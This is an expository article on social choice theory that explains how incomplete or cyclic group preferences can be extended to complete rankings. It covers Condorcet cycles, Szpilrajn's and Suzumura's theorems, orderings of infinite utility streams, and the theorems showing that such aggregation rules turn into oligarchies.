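# Completing incomplete and intransitive group preferences

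## Why group preferences have gaps and cycles

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into a collective decision or ranking. The options may be candidates in an election, budgets a committee is considering or policies for a society. Much of the theory is about finding a single ranking of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed.

If a group ranks one option above another only when all its members agree, its ranking has gaps wherever they disagree. Following the majority on each pair instead can produce cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. Various procedures, some more than two centuries old, turn a relation with gaps or cycles into a full ranking. They differ in what they add to the members' shared judgments and in which judgments they overrule.

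### Relations and their properties

A preference relation on a set of options is a set of ordered pairs that contains (x, y) when x is at least as good as y, which is called weak preference. Strict preference for x over y means that the relation contains (x, y) but not (y, x), as for a diner who finds soup at least as good as salad but not the reverse. Indifference, or a tie, means that the relation contains both pairs, as with two bowls of soup from the same pot. If it contains neither pair, the two options are unranked. For example, a juror for a literary prize may be unable to say that the novel is at least as good as the poems, or the reverse. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) calls this third part of a relation the incomparable part and treats it separately from indifference.

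Four properties do most of the work. The last column gives a relation that lacks the property.

| Property | What it requires | A relation without it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other | The juror's, on the novel and the poems |
| Transitivity | If x is at least as good as y, and y as z, then x is at least as good as z | x tied with y, y tied with z, but z better than x |
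| Quasi-transitivity | If x is better than y, and y than z, then x is better than z | x better than y, y better than z, but x tied with z |
| Acyclicity | No chain of strict preferences leads back to its start | x better than y, y better than z, z better than x |

Transitivity implies quasi-transitivity, which implies acyclicity, but neither converse is true. A quasi-ordering is a relation that is transitive and reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself). A complete quasi-ordering is called an ordering, which is a full ranking that allows ties.

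Why would anyone settle for less than transitivity? Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2023), in *Suzumura consistency and minimal quasi-transitive extensions*, recall a thought experiment by R. Duncan Luce about sugar in coffee. Most people cannot tell a cup from one with 0.1 grams more sugar. Apply transitivity over and over and it follows that they cannot tell 10 grams from none, which is absurd. A drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups and prefers the unsweetened cup to the very sweet one has a quasi-transitive relation, and there is nothing obviously wrong with this drinker. Bossert and colleagues have a second doubt, about incomplete relations. If x is at least as good as y, and y as z, it seems reasonable to rule out that z is better than x, but x and z might still be unranked. (Suzumura consistency, which forbids any cycle of weak preferences with a strict one in it, asks for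 just that much.)

### One election, two group relations

Take three voters and four options. Voter 1 ranks them a, b, c, d from best to worst; voter 2 ranks them b, c, d, a; voter 3 ranks them c, d, a, b. Each voter has a complete and transitive ranking without ties. Four options make six pairs:

| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | a | b | a | a over b, 2 to 1 | unranked |
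| b, c | b | b | c | b over c, 2 to 1 | unranked |
| b, d | b | b | d | b over d, 2 to 1 | unranked |
| a, c | a | c | c | c over a, 2 to 1 | unranked |
| a, d | a | d | d | d over a, 2 to 1 | unranked |
| c, d | c | c | c | c over d, 3 to 0 | c over d |

The last column is the Pareto relation, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every member does. It is transitive if the members' own rankings are, because when everyone puts x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, everyone puts x at least as high as z. Nishimura and Ok (2023) call it the most prominent example of an incomplete group preference in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, and think it prudent to model a committee or a family this way, since its members may disagree.

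The drawback is that the relation ranks few pairs. Here it ranks only one pair out of six, and adding a voter could remove that ranking but could never add another. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman 2024) gives a starker case, in which each person is either well off or badly off. The Pareto relation does not rank a world where a million people are well off above a world where only one person is, provided that person is not among the million. That person is worse off in the first world, and one such person is enough to block the ranking.

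Majority voting, by contrast, ranks every pair when there are three voters and no ties on the ballots. But here the majority preferences form a cycle, since a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. The margin, meaning the number of voters for the winner of a pair minus the number against, is 3 for c over d and 1 for each of the other five pairs.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this phenomenon in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives a version in which one third of a group ranks x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the last third z, x, y. Two-thirds majorities then favour x over y, y over z, and z over x. The group's preferences are cyclic even though no member's are, because a different pair of thirds makes up each majority. The example also has no Condorcet winner, which is an option that beats or ties with every other in pairwise votes. The four-option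 election has none either, because a loses to c and d, b loses to a, c loses to b, and d loses to b and c.

*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) proves that a complete relation can be checked for transitivity by looking at its options three at a time. In the election, the triples a, b, c and a, b, d are cyclic, and the other two are transitive. There is also a longer cycle, in which d beats a, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats d. Restoring transitivity by following the chain from d to c would make d at least as good as c, even though all three voters prefer c to d. A careless repair of a cycle can therefore contradict even the comparisons on which all voters agree.

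Even when there is a Condorcet winner, majority preferences can still cycle among the other options, which matters if the group wants a full ranking. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this problem extends beyond majority voting to every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimity and decides each pair separately.

### A gap is not a tie

Slightly improving one of two options can show whether a gap between them is a tie. Suppose the members cannot agree on how to rank a and d. If a and d are equally good, a slight improvement to a should make it better than d. If the members still cannot agree after the improvement, a and d were not tied.

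Philosophers call this reasoning the small-improvement argument, and its best-known illustration is Joseph Raz's. A person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one, but most people do not feel that it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the version for preferences is older than the one for values: Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, and Luce published a form of it in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa.

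In the four-option election, c can serve as a small improvement on d, because everyone agrees that c is better. Unanimity ranks neither a nor d above the other. If they were tied, transitivity would put c above a, but c is not unanimously better than a because voter 1 puts a first. Declaring every gap a tie therefore makes c tied with a and a tied with d, while c is still better than d. This relation is complete and quasi-transitive but not transitive, so it is not a ranking.

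Critics of the argument object that the two careers may have a definite order that we don't know, or that "better than" may be vague. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes the second objection, arguing that the test cannot distinguish true incomparability from the indeterminacy of vague comparatives. Ruth Chang accepts that neither career is better and that the two are not equal, but holds that they are still comparable because they stand in a fourth relation, "on a par".

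These objections are weaker against a group's unanimity relation than against Raz's example of careers. We can check whether all three voters rank c above a by reading their ballots, so nothing about it is vague or hidden. Chang's view doesn't change the difference between a gap and a tie. The objections become stronger if we interpret the Pareto relation as a judgment about what is truly better for the group, because there may then be a fact about a and d that the ballots don't show.

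### Gaps in the preference and gaps in the record

The economist Amartya Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, distinguishes two kinds of incompleteness. Incompleteness is assertive when the reasoning is finished and a pair is still unranked. In Sen's example, Ashraf can stop a terrorist group from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill no one, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf may think it through and still find neither outcome at least as good as the other. Incompleteness is tentative when more information or thought might settle the ranking. It was probably tentative for Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks, because one stack was very likely larger and the ass could not work out which.

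Tentative gaps in group preferences often come from the data. Nishimura and Ok note that much of computational social choice treats voters' preferences as incomplete only because the ballots don't reveal all of them.

Suppose voter 3 had listed c as first choice and left the rest blank. Voters 1 and 2 already disagree about how a compares with b, c and d, so those gaps in the Pareto relation are permanent, whatever voter 3 thinks. Voters 1 and 2 both prefer b to d, so whether the group is unanimous on that pair depends on a preference that voter 3 has but did not report, and the sensible remedy is to ask. Asking would not fill the gap between a and b, where a full ranking requires some principle for settling disagreements. It would be a mistake to justify such a principle as an estimate of what the group "really" prefers.

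### What counts as a completion

A completion of a relation is an ordering that keeps all of its weak and strict preferences. If x is at least as good as y in the relation, or strictly better, the same holds in the completion. Nishimura and Ok use this definition for quasi-orderings, so that a completion preserves indifferences as well as strict preferences.

Without the second half, which preserves strict preferences, the task would be trivial. Ranking all four options as tied would give a complete, transitive relation that contains every possible weak preference, including "c is at least as good as d". But it would lose the one thing the voters agreed on, that c is better than d. Without the first half, which preserves weak preferences, the relation could rank one option above another for no reason, even if all the members were indifferent between them.

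Goodman and Lederman say that a relation "weakly extends" another if it preserves the weak preferences, and "extends" it if it preserves the strict ones too. They work with the weaker notion because their axioms permit arbitrary preferences, which a weak extension can turn into ties. For example, the axioms permit a ranking that prefers a world where only Ann is well off to one where only Bob is, and they also permit the opposite ranking. A tie is a fair way to treat an arbitrary preference but a poor way to treat a unanimous one.

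Even the full definition allows many completions. Four options have 75 possible rankings, counting those with ties, and 31 of them put c above d. All 31 are completions of the Pareto relation in the election, and some put a at the top while others put it at the bottom. Any procedure that fills the gaps needs some basis for choosing among them.

The majority relation in the same election has no completion, because an ordering that kept all its strict preferences would have to put a above b, b above c and c above a. A procedure for cycles must therefore overrule some majority, so it gives a "completion" only in a weaker sense. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) uses the term "Condorcet completion methods" for rules that pick the Condorcet winner when there is one and differ only in how they handle a cycle.

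### What a group wants a completion for

The first use of an ordering is to make choices. Nobody knows in advance which options will be available, since a candidate may withdraw or a plan may turn out to be illegal. With an ordering, the group can find a best option, or several tied for best, in any finite set of options.

The two defective relations fail at this in opposite ways. An option is maximal if no available option is strictly preferred to it. From the menu a, b, d, the Pareto relation makes all three maximal and gives no further guidance. From the menu a, b, c, the majority relation makes none of them maximal, because each loses to another. A completion of the Pareto relation narrows the field without ever picking an option that the members unanimously rank below another on the menu. (Sen thinks that choosing any maximal option is good enough, in which case the narrowing is a convenience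 and not a demand of reason.)

The second use shows up when a group makes several choices in a row. The three voters could decide by majority vote, first b against c, then the winner against a, then that winner against d. Option b wins the first vote, a the second and d the third. The group ends up with d, although every member prefers c. If they instead vote on a against b, then the winner against c, then that winner against d, c wins, so whoever sets the agenda can pick the outcome.

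If the group must pay a small fee for each change, it can lose money and end up where it started. From c, majorities will pay to move to b, then to a, then to d, and all three voters will then pay to return to c. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

Gaps can also leave a group worse off. A group that holds c might swap it for a, and then swap a for d. Unanimity doesn't rank a against c or d against a, but everyone thinks d is worse than c. *Transitivity and Completeness*, a chapter of an open textbook on decision theory, grants that this kind of argument is less compelling than the one against cycles, because it assumes that a group may freely swap options it cannot rank. A group could refuse such swaps. If it adopts a completion, it doesn't need a special policy, because transitivity guarantees that it never gets from c to d as long as it moves only to options at least as good as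 the one it holds.

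## Which relations can be extended to a complete ranking

A group's preferences always have a completion if they form a quasi-ordering, as a Pareto relation does when the members' own preferences are transitive. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930. Szpilrajn considered only strict preferences and proved that any transitive relation in which no option ranks above itself can be extended to a full ranking without ties. Economists mostly use a version that covers quasi-orderings, which allow ties. Kenneth Arrow stated this version, and Bengt Hansson published a proof in 1968.

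### Building a completion

With finitely many options, a group can build a completion in four steps.

1. Merge options that are tied into a single class.
2. Find a class that has no other class above it.
3. Put that class at the top of the ranking and remove it from the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining classes, putting each one below the last.

Step 2 always has a class to pick. If we start from any class and keep moving to a better one, transitivity rules out a return to an earlier class, so we must reach a class with none better. The finished ranking keeps every tie, because tied options are in the same class. It also keeps every strict preference, because a class is removed only after all the classes above it.

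In the four-option election, the Pareto relation has only one strict preference, c over d, so a, b and c can each be ranked first. Picking a, b, c, d in that order gives voter 1's ranking, and picking c, d, a, b gives voter 3's. The recipe yields 12 of the 31 completions. The other 19 contain ties, which the group can produce by removing several undominated classes together and ranking them equal.

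With infinitely many options, the recipe may have no starting point, because an endless series of improvements has no top. Szpilrajn's proof instead starts by filling a single gap. *Generalizations of Szpilrajn's Theorem in economic and game theories* (Andrikopoulos, 2017) sets out the proof's two steps. Suppose x and y are unranked, and we place x above y. Transitivity then requires us to place every option at least as good as x above every option that y is at least as good as. (In the election, placing a above c also places a above d.) These additions restore transitivity without contradicting any existing strict preference. They could contradict one only if y had already been at least as good as x, but x and y were unranked.

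The second step fills all the gaps at once, using the set of all quasi-orderings that keep the original's weak and strict preferences. If some of these form a chain, in which one of any two extends the other, their union also belongs to the set. By Zorn's lemma, which is equivalent to the axiom of choice, the set therefore has at least one maximal member, meaning one that no other member extends. This quasi-ordering has no gaps, because the first step would fill any gap and so extend it.

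Zorn's lemma gives no method for finding this ranking. This doesn't matter if the options can be listed, even in an infinite list, because we can then go through the unranked pairs in order and rank each one. But some sets of options are too large to list, and for those the lack of a method is a serious problem.

### Suzumura's test

A relation has a completion exactly when it is Suzumura-consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. It does not have to be transitive. Bossert (2018) explains in *Suzumura-consistent relations* that Szpilrajn's theorem gives a sufficient condition for a completion, and that the economist Kotaro Suzumura found this necessary and sufficient condition in 1976.

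One half of the proof shows that a relation has no completion if it contains a cycle with a strict preference. Suppose x is at least as good as y, y is at least as good as z, and z is strictly better than x. A completion must keep all three preferences. By transitivity, the first two require it to rank x at least as high as z, which contradicts the third. The same reasoning works for longer cycles.

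For the other half, we start with a Suzumura-consistent relation and extend it to its transitive closure, in which every option is at least as good as itself and x is at least as good as z whenever a chain of weak preferences leads from x to z. The closure is a quasi-ordering, so it has a completion by Szpilrajn's theorem. The closure could turn an original strict preference for x over y into a tie only if a chain led from y back to x, and Suzumura consistency forbids such a cycle. The closure therefore keeps all the original preferences, and so does its completion.

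The majority relation in the election fails the test because it cycles through a, b and c. The Pareto relation passes because no chain leads from d back to c.

Acyclicity and quasi-transitivity do not guarantee that a relation has a completion, because they restrict only strict preferences. If the group declares the gaps in its Pareto relation to be ties, c is better than d, but a is tied with both. This relation is quasi-transitive, but a completion would have to keep c above d and also keep both ties, which by transitivity make c and d tied. Similarly, no complete ranking of the cups can keep all the indifferences of Luce's coffee drinker and also put the unsweetened cup above the very sweet one.

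Quasi-transitivity isn't necessary either. If x is better than y and y is better than z, but x and z are unranked, the relation is not quasi-transitive, yet the ranking x, y, z completes it. Suzumura consistency is weaker than transitivity only when some pairs are unranked. Suppose that a complete relation ranks x no lower than y, and y no lower than z. If x were not at least as good as z, then z would be strictly better than x, creating a cycle that Suzumura consistency forbids. Replacing transitivity with Suzumura consistency therefore makes no difference for a voting rule that ranks every pair, but it may help when a rule leaves some pairs unranked.

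A group's unanimity relation can also fail the test if the group counts people with no preference as consenting. Suppose voter 1 compares only a and b and prefers a, voter 2 compares only b and c and prefers b, and voter 3 compares only c and a and prefers c. If the group ranks one option above another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, it ranks a above b, b above c, and c above a. The philosopher Larry Temkin found this pattern in 1987 in comparisons between outcomes in which different people exist, since someone who is missing from one outcome has no preference between the two.

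Requiring wider support does not necessarily prevent cycles. In *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*, Sakamoto (2024) considers a rule that ranks one outcome above another only if all but one of the people strictly prefer it and the remaining person does not object. Even this rule produces cycles when that person may be missing from one of the outcomes. The Pareto relation avoids cycles because it leaves a pair unranked if even one person's opinion is missing, so it ranks fewer pairs.

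### What all the completions share

Completions of the same relation can differ on any pair that the relation leaves unranked. In 1941 Dushnik and Miller proved that a strict partial ordering is the intersection of all the strict rankings that extend it. Donaldson and Weymark proved the corresponding result for quasi-orderings and their completions in 1998, and Bossert (1999) showed how to derive it from Dushnik and Miller's theorem.

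*Single-crossing dominance* (2019) uses Suzumura's theorem to prove that if a quasi-ordering does not rank b at least as high as a, then at least one of its completions ranks a strictly above b. So if a and b are unranked, some completions put a strictly above b and others put b strictly above a. The only preferences that all completions share are therefore the original ones.

In the election, 13 of the 31 completions put a above b, 13 put b above a, and 5 tie them. For a and d, 19 put a higher, 7 put d higher, and 5 tie them. The second count is uneven because c must be above d, which leaves fewer high places for d. It is a reason to rank a above d only if every completion deserves equal weight, and the voters have not agreed to that. The Pareto relation is equally compatible with all 31 completions.

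The Pareto relation also omits much of the information in the members' preferences. Suppose one member of a two-person committee ranks the options a, b, c, d and the other ranks them c, d, b, a. They agree only that c is better than d, so their Pareto relation is the same as that of the three voters. A procedure that uses only the Pareto relation must therefore treat the two groups alike, although a majority of the three voters prefers d to a and the committee is split on that pair.

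If a group has a principle for ranking some of the options it has left unranked, it can often find a completion that follows that principle. Arrow proved that when no two options in a set are ranked against each other, we can rank the set in any way and some completion of the whole relation will agree with that ranking. In the election, a, b and c form such a set, so each of their 13 possible rankings agrees with some completion.

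Gaps elsewhere cannot be filled as freely, because choices that are acceptable separately may clash. Putting d above a is compatible with the Pareto relation, and so is putting a above c, but doing both gives a cycle, since c is above d. *Conditional ordering extensions* (Alcantud, 2008) gives an example with bundles of two goods, written as pairs of quantities, in which a bundle is at least as good as another if it contains at least as much of both goods. We can complete this relation so that (0, 1) is better than (1, ½), by giving the second good four times the weight of the first. Or we can make (½, ½) better than (0, 2), by reversing the weights. Doing both would give a cycle, because (1, ½) contains at least as much of each good as (½, ½), and (0, 2) at least as much as (0, 1).

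Alcantud proves that a completion can include any finite list of additional strict preferences unless the list and the original relation together form a cycle that uses one of the additions.

### Completing a ranking of infinite populations

Economists who study the distant future often compare utility streams, which are infinite lists of numbers recording how well off each generation is. According to Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, the usual criteria in growth theory either favour present generations or leave some streams unranked. Svensson looked for a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Strong Pareto means that a stream is better than another if at least one generation is better off in it and none is worse off. Finite anonymity means that rearranging the utilities of finitely many generations makes a stream neither better nor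 worse.

The starting point is the Suppes–Sen grading principle, a quasi-ordering. It ranks one stream at least as high as another if, after some finite rearrangement of the second stream, every generation does at least as well in the first. This relation satisfies both properties but leaves many pairs of streams unranked. For instance, it does not rank 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because after any finite rearrangement of one stream, each still has the higher value at infinitely many dates.

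Szpilrajn's theorem implies that the grading principle has a completion. Any completion satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, because both properties concern pairs that the grading principle already ranks, and a completion preserves the principle's strict preferences and ties. Alcantud notes that, conversely, every complete ranking with both properties is a completion of the grading principle.

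A completion may lose some properties of the relation it completes, including impartiality. Finite anonymity covers only finite rearrangements. Under a fuller requirement, permutation invariance, the ranking of two outcomes should stay the same if we rearrange both in the same way, even by moving infinitely many people. The Pareto relation satisfies this requirement, but no complete ranking that respects strong Pareto can. Goodman and Lederman give a short proof, which they credit to Amanda Askell.

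The people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is either well off or badly off. In world O only the odd-numbered people are well off, and in world E only the even-numbered people are. World O⁻ is like O except that person 1 is badly off. By strong Pareto, O is better than O⁻.

Swapping person 1 with person 2, person 3 with person 4, and so on turns O into E and E into O. If O were better than E, permutation invariance would also make E better than O, which is impossible. E can't be better than O for the same reason. A complete ranking must therefore rank them as equally good, and since O is better than O⁻, E must be better than O⁻ too.

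But we can also leave person 1 alone and swap person 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. This exchanges E and O⁻, so if E is better than O⁻, then O⁻ must also be better than E, which is a contradiction.

When there are finitely many options, a group can avoid arbitrary favouritism by removing all the undominated classes together at each step and ranking them equal. The tie between O and E leads to a contradiction because an infinite group of people can swap places with only part of itself. Svensson's rankings avoid this contradiction by treating some worlds differently merely because of who is well off in them. Finite anonymity does not rule this out, because both swaps move infinitely many people.

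For the case of two welfare levels, Goodman and Lederman find the largest relation that satisfies both permutation invariance and strong Pareto. It ranks one world at least as high as another if only finitely many people are worse off in it and at least as many are better off. Unlike the Pareto relation, it always ranks a world with a million well-off people above a world with only one. It leaves two worlds unranked exactly when infinitely many people are better off in the first and infinitely many are better off in the second, and no relation that satisfies both axioms can rank any such pair.

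### Rankings that nobody can describe

Svensson's argument shows that a complete ranking exists but does not produce one. In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proves that no argument can produce one, because any ranking that is complete, transitive, strongly Paretian and finitely anonymous is non-measurable. This means that if we draw two streams at random, the probability that the first ranks at least as high as the second is undefined.

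The proof is easiest to follow with two utility levels. Tossing a fair coin for each generation produces a random stream, and a second set of tosses produces another. Suppose that the first stream has a definite probability of being better than the second. By finite anonymity, finite rearrangements of either stream don't affect the ranking, so the Hewitt–Savage zero-one law implies that this probability is 0 or 1. By symmetry, the second stream is equally likely to be better than the first. The two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0, and the two streams are almost certain to tie.

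It follows that some stream x ties with almost every other stream. Suppose we turn over the first generation's coin in every stream that ties with x. By strong Pareto, each of these streams becomes strictly better or strictly worse, so none of them still ties with x. But turning over one fair coin does not change any probabilities, so the original streams and the altered ones would form two sets with no member in common, each with probability 1, which is impossible.

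Mathematicians already knew that proving the existence of a non-measurable set requires a strong form of the axiom of choice. In 1970 Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable. The model satisfies the standard Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms and a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices made one after another. As Zame points out, almost all of formal economics and classical analysis needs only these axioms. Solovay's model contains no ranking of the kind Svensson wanted, so these axioms do not imply that one exists.

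Even with the full axiom of choice, no formula can be proved to define such a ranking. Zame shows this using a second model of Solovay's, in which the axiom of choice holds but every set of real numbers that a formula can define is measurable. Such rankings exist in that model, but no formula defines any of them.

Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, uses non-Ramsey sets to reach a similar conclusion from a weaker Pareto condition, which applies only when infinitely many generations gain. A non-Ramsey set is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers, chosen so that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets inside the collection and others outside it. Lauwers shows how to build such a collection from any complete ranking of the required kind, but the collection's existence cannot be proved from the axioms that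 hold in Solovay's first model. A ranking that satisfies the conditions must therefore have gaps or lack an explicit description. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social welfare relations and irregular sets*, find that the complete rankings need even more of the axiom of choice than non-measurable and non-Ramsey sets do.

Lauwers also describes a way of completing the ranking that makes its arbitrariness easier to see. The method sorts all sets of dates into "large" and "small" ones. Exactly one of any set and its complement is large, and finite sets are small. The dates that two large sets have in common also form a large set, and any set that contains a large one is large. One stream then ranks at least as high as another if its running total is at least as high on a large set of dates. For 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the totals are equal at even dates, and the first stream is ahead by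 1 at odd dates. The streams therefore tie if the even dates are large, and the first is better if the odd dates are large. The welfare of the generations doesn't determine which set is large, and nobody can give an explicit description of the whole sorting.

One of Zame's results is wrong. It implied that almost all pairs of streams must be tied in any such ranking. Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*. They merge the streams that are finite rearrangements of one another and apply Szpilrajn's original theorem, which creates no new ties. The resulting ranking has almost no tied pairs. The mistake does not affect the other theorems, so a complete ranking can strictly rank almost all pairs even though nobody can work out how it ranks most of them.

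Explicit rankings become possible when the Pareto condition is weaker. Whether one exists then depends on which utility levels a generation can have, as the table shows. All the rankings in the table are complete, transitive and finitely anonymous.

| A stream must be better if no generation loses and … gain | When an explicit ranking exists |
|---|---|
| one or more generations | Never, if there are at least two utility levels |
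| infinitely many generations | Never, if there are at least two utility levels |
| a share of generations that tends to 100% | Only if the number of utility levels is finite |
| all but finitely many generations | Only if the levels contain no series that rises and falls without end |

The third row's result comes from *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020), and the last row's comes from Dubey and Laguzzi's *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026). The forbidden series in the last row is ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest member.

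When the utility levels are 1, 2, 3 and so on, their rule first compares how many generations each stream has at the lowest level, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal and finite, the rule moves up to the next level. If both are infinite, the streams tie. The rule can therefore ignore very large improvements. If every generation starts at level 1 and every second one is raised to level 2, infinitely many generations gain and none loses. The new stream still ties with the old one, because both have infinitely many generations at level 1.

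An explicit ranking can exist even when the horizon is infinite. A discounted sum of utilities is explicit and complete, but it gives later generations less weight and so violates finite anonymity. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* that some explicit rankings favour equality. One of their axioms makes a stream better if a richer generation loses and a poorer one gains, without the richer becoming the poorer of the two. If every set of possible utility levels has a lowest member, they can describe a complete ranking that satisfies this axiom.

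### Using a ranking that exists only in principle

Suppose a government has to choose between two climate policies whose effects never end, and the grading principle does not rank them. Svensson's theorem guarantees that a complete ranking exists, but officials cannot use it to find out which policy ranks higher. Nor can they defend a policy by pointing out that some acceptable ranking places it higher, because by the intersection theorem other rankings with the same two properties place the other policy higher. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared such existence proofs to being told that there is a treasure somewhere, but not where. Lauwers adds that in this case it is certain that nobody will ever disclose the location.

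Still, the theorem shows that strong Pareto, finite anonymity, completeness and transitivity are consistent. Anyone who says that equal treatment of generations is incoherent must therefore assume something more, such as permutation invariance or the requirement that a real-valued function represent the ranking. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that the second of these is incompatible with those four conditions.

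The theorem is also useful in practice, because a government makes only finitely many decisions. Alcantud shows how to test whether a finite list of judgments about streams agrees with at least one complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity, without having to identify that ranking. For strict preferences, we add the judgments to the grading principle and look for a cycle that uses one of them.

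Let x be the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … and y the stream 0, 1, 0, 1, …. Suppose officials judge y better than x, and later judge x better than a third stream z, which is y with the first generation's utility raised from 0 to 1. Their list of judgments fails the test because z is better than y by strong Pareto, so the three preferences form a cycle. "x is better than y" and "y is better than x" each pass the test on their own, so the officials still need a reason to choose between them.

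## Rules that decide each pair separately

The simplest way to fill the gaps in a Pareto relation is to treat each one as a tie. Amartya Sen named this procedure the Pareto extension rule. The resulting relation is complete, but its indifference can be intransitive. In the four-option election, a ties with both c and d although c is above d, so the result is not a completion.

The rule does keep strict preference transitive, and it settles each pair using only the members' rankings of that pair. Sen proved in 1970 that no other rule satisfies the conditions in the middle column below. In *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, Weymark (1984) proved a matching theorem for groups that require full transitivity and accept gaps. The only rule that qualifies in that case is the strong Pareto rule, which adopts the Pareto relation as the group's preference.

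| Condition | Sen's theorem | Weymark's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every combination of member orderings | required | required |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how members rank x and y | required | required |
| Strong Pareto: if everyone puts x at least as high as y, so does the group, and strictly so if anyone does | required | required |
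| Anonymity: swapping ballots between members changes nothing | required | required |
| Completeness of the group's relation | required | not required |
| Coherence of the group's relation | quasi-transitive | transitive |
| The only rule that qualifies | Pareto extension rule | strong Pareto rule |

For a single choice, it doesn't matter which of the two rules a group uses, because both give the same strict preferences and so leave the same maximal options, which in the election are a, b and c. The rules differ in how they compare a and d. A tie should break when one option improves, but ties under the Pareto extension rule often don't. Duddy and Piggins (2016), in *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*, find Weymark's approach more attractive because they consider transitivity more compelling than completeness. They cite Robert Aumann, who in 1962 called completeness perhaps the most questionable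 axiom of utility theory, and they think the case against it is even stronger for groups than for individuals.

### Why these rules are oligarchies

Under either rule, one dissenter can block any ranking. In the academic year 1969–70, the philosopher Allan Gibbard asked whether a group could do better by giving up anonymity, or by respecting unanimity only when everyone's preference is strict (a condition called weak Pareto). He was responding to Frederic Schick's proposal to allow intransitive indifference. His paper, *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, came out only in 2014.

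Gibbard proved that every rule satisfying unrestricted domain, independence and weak Pareto, and whose results are complete and quasi-transitive, is an oligarchy. Such a rule has a unique set of members, the oligarchs, and the group ranks x above y whenever they all strictly prefer x to y, whatever the other members prefer. Each oligarch also has a veto, because the group cannot rank y above x if even one of them prefers x to y. When oligarchs disagree about a pair, the group ties it. Gibbard called this a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the right of any deputy in the old Polish parliament to block a decision.

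Weymark proves a more general version that does not assume completeness. The two-step proof needs at least three options and a finite number of members. A set of members is decisive if, for every pair of options, the group ranks one above the other whenever everyone in the set does.

The first step shows that if G can decide one pair against everyone else's opposition, it can decide every pair. Suppose the group ranks x above y whenever all members of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take a third option z, and let the members of G rank x, y, z in that order, while everyone else puts y above both x and z. The group ranks x above y by assumption and y above z by unanimity, so it ranks x above z. This holds however the outsiders rank x and z, so by independence the group ranks x above z whenever all members of G do. If we instead let the members of G rank z, x, y in that order,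 and everyone else put x below both z and y, the same reasoning gives z above y. Repeating these two arguments covers every pair, so G is decisive.

The second step starts with a smallest decisive set, which exists because all the group's members together are decisive by weak Pareto. Suppose that some members of this set prefer x to y, but the group ranks y above x. Let those members place a third option w between x and y, let the rest of the set put w below both, and let outsiders put w above y. Everyone in the set prefers x to w, so the group ranks x above w. Nobody's preference between x and y has changed, so the group still ranks y above x, and therefore y above w. But only the rest of the set prefers y to w, so by the first step they are decisive on their own. This contradicts the choice of a smallest decisive set, so every member of the set has a veto.

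If the group's relation must be complete, a disagreement between two oligarchs must produce a tie, which is Gibbard's result. If the relation must be transitive, the second step also rules out a tie between x and y, because "y ties with x" and "x is above w" would again put y above w, so the group must leave the pair unranked. Anonymity makes everyone an oligarch, and strong Pareto settles the pairs on which some members are indifferent and the others agree. Weymark derives both theorems in the table this way.

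A smaller oligarchy ranks more pairs but represents fewer people. In the election, an oligarchy of all three voters ranks one of the six pairs. Voters 1 and 2 would rank three, as would voters 2 and 3, while voters 1 and 3 would rank two. A single voter would rank all six. Duddy and Piggins quote Gibbard, who called such a system "a terrible way to govern a large group". It is undemocratic if there are few oligarchs, and the slightest controversy paralyses it if there are many.

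Oligarchic rules also treat all options alike. Weymark points out that when no member is indifferent, the group's ranking depends only on the ballots, not on what the options are. Such a rule could not, for instance, require more support for amending a constitution than for keeping it.

Quasi-transitivity may give up too much, but requiring group preferences to be semiorders, a smaller relaxation of transitivity, brings back dictatorship, as Blair and Pollak (1979) show in *Collective rationality and dictatorship*. In a semiorder, each option has a score, and x is better than y only when x's score is higher by more than some fixed amount. Indifference can be intransitive, as it is for Luce's coffee drinker, but only because some differences are too small to notice.

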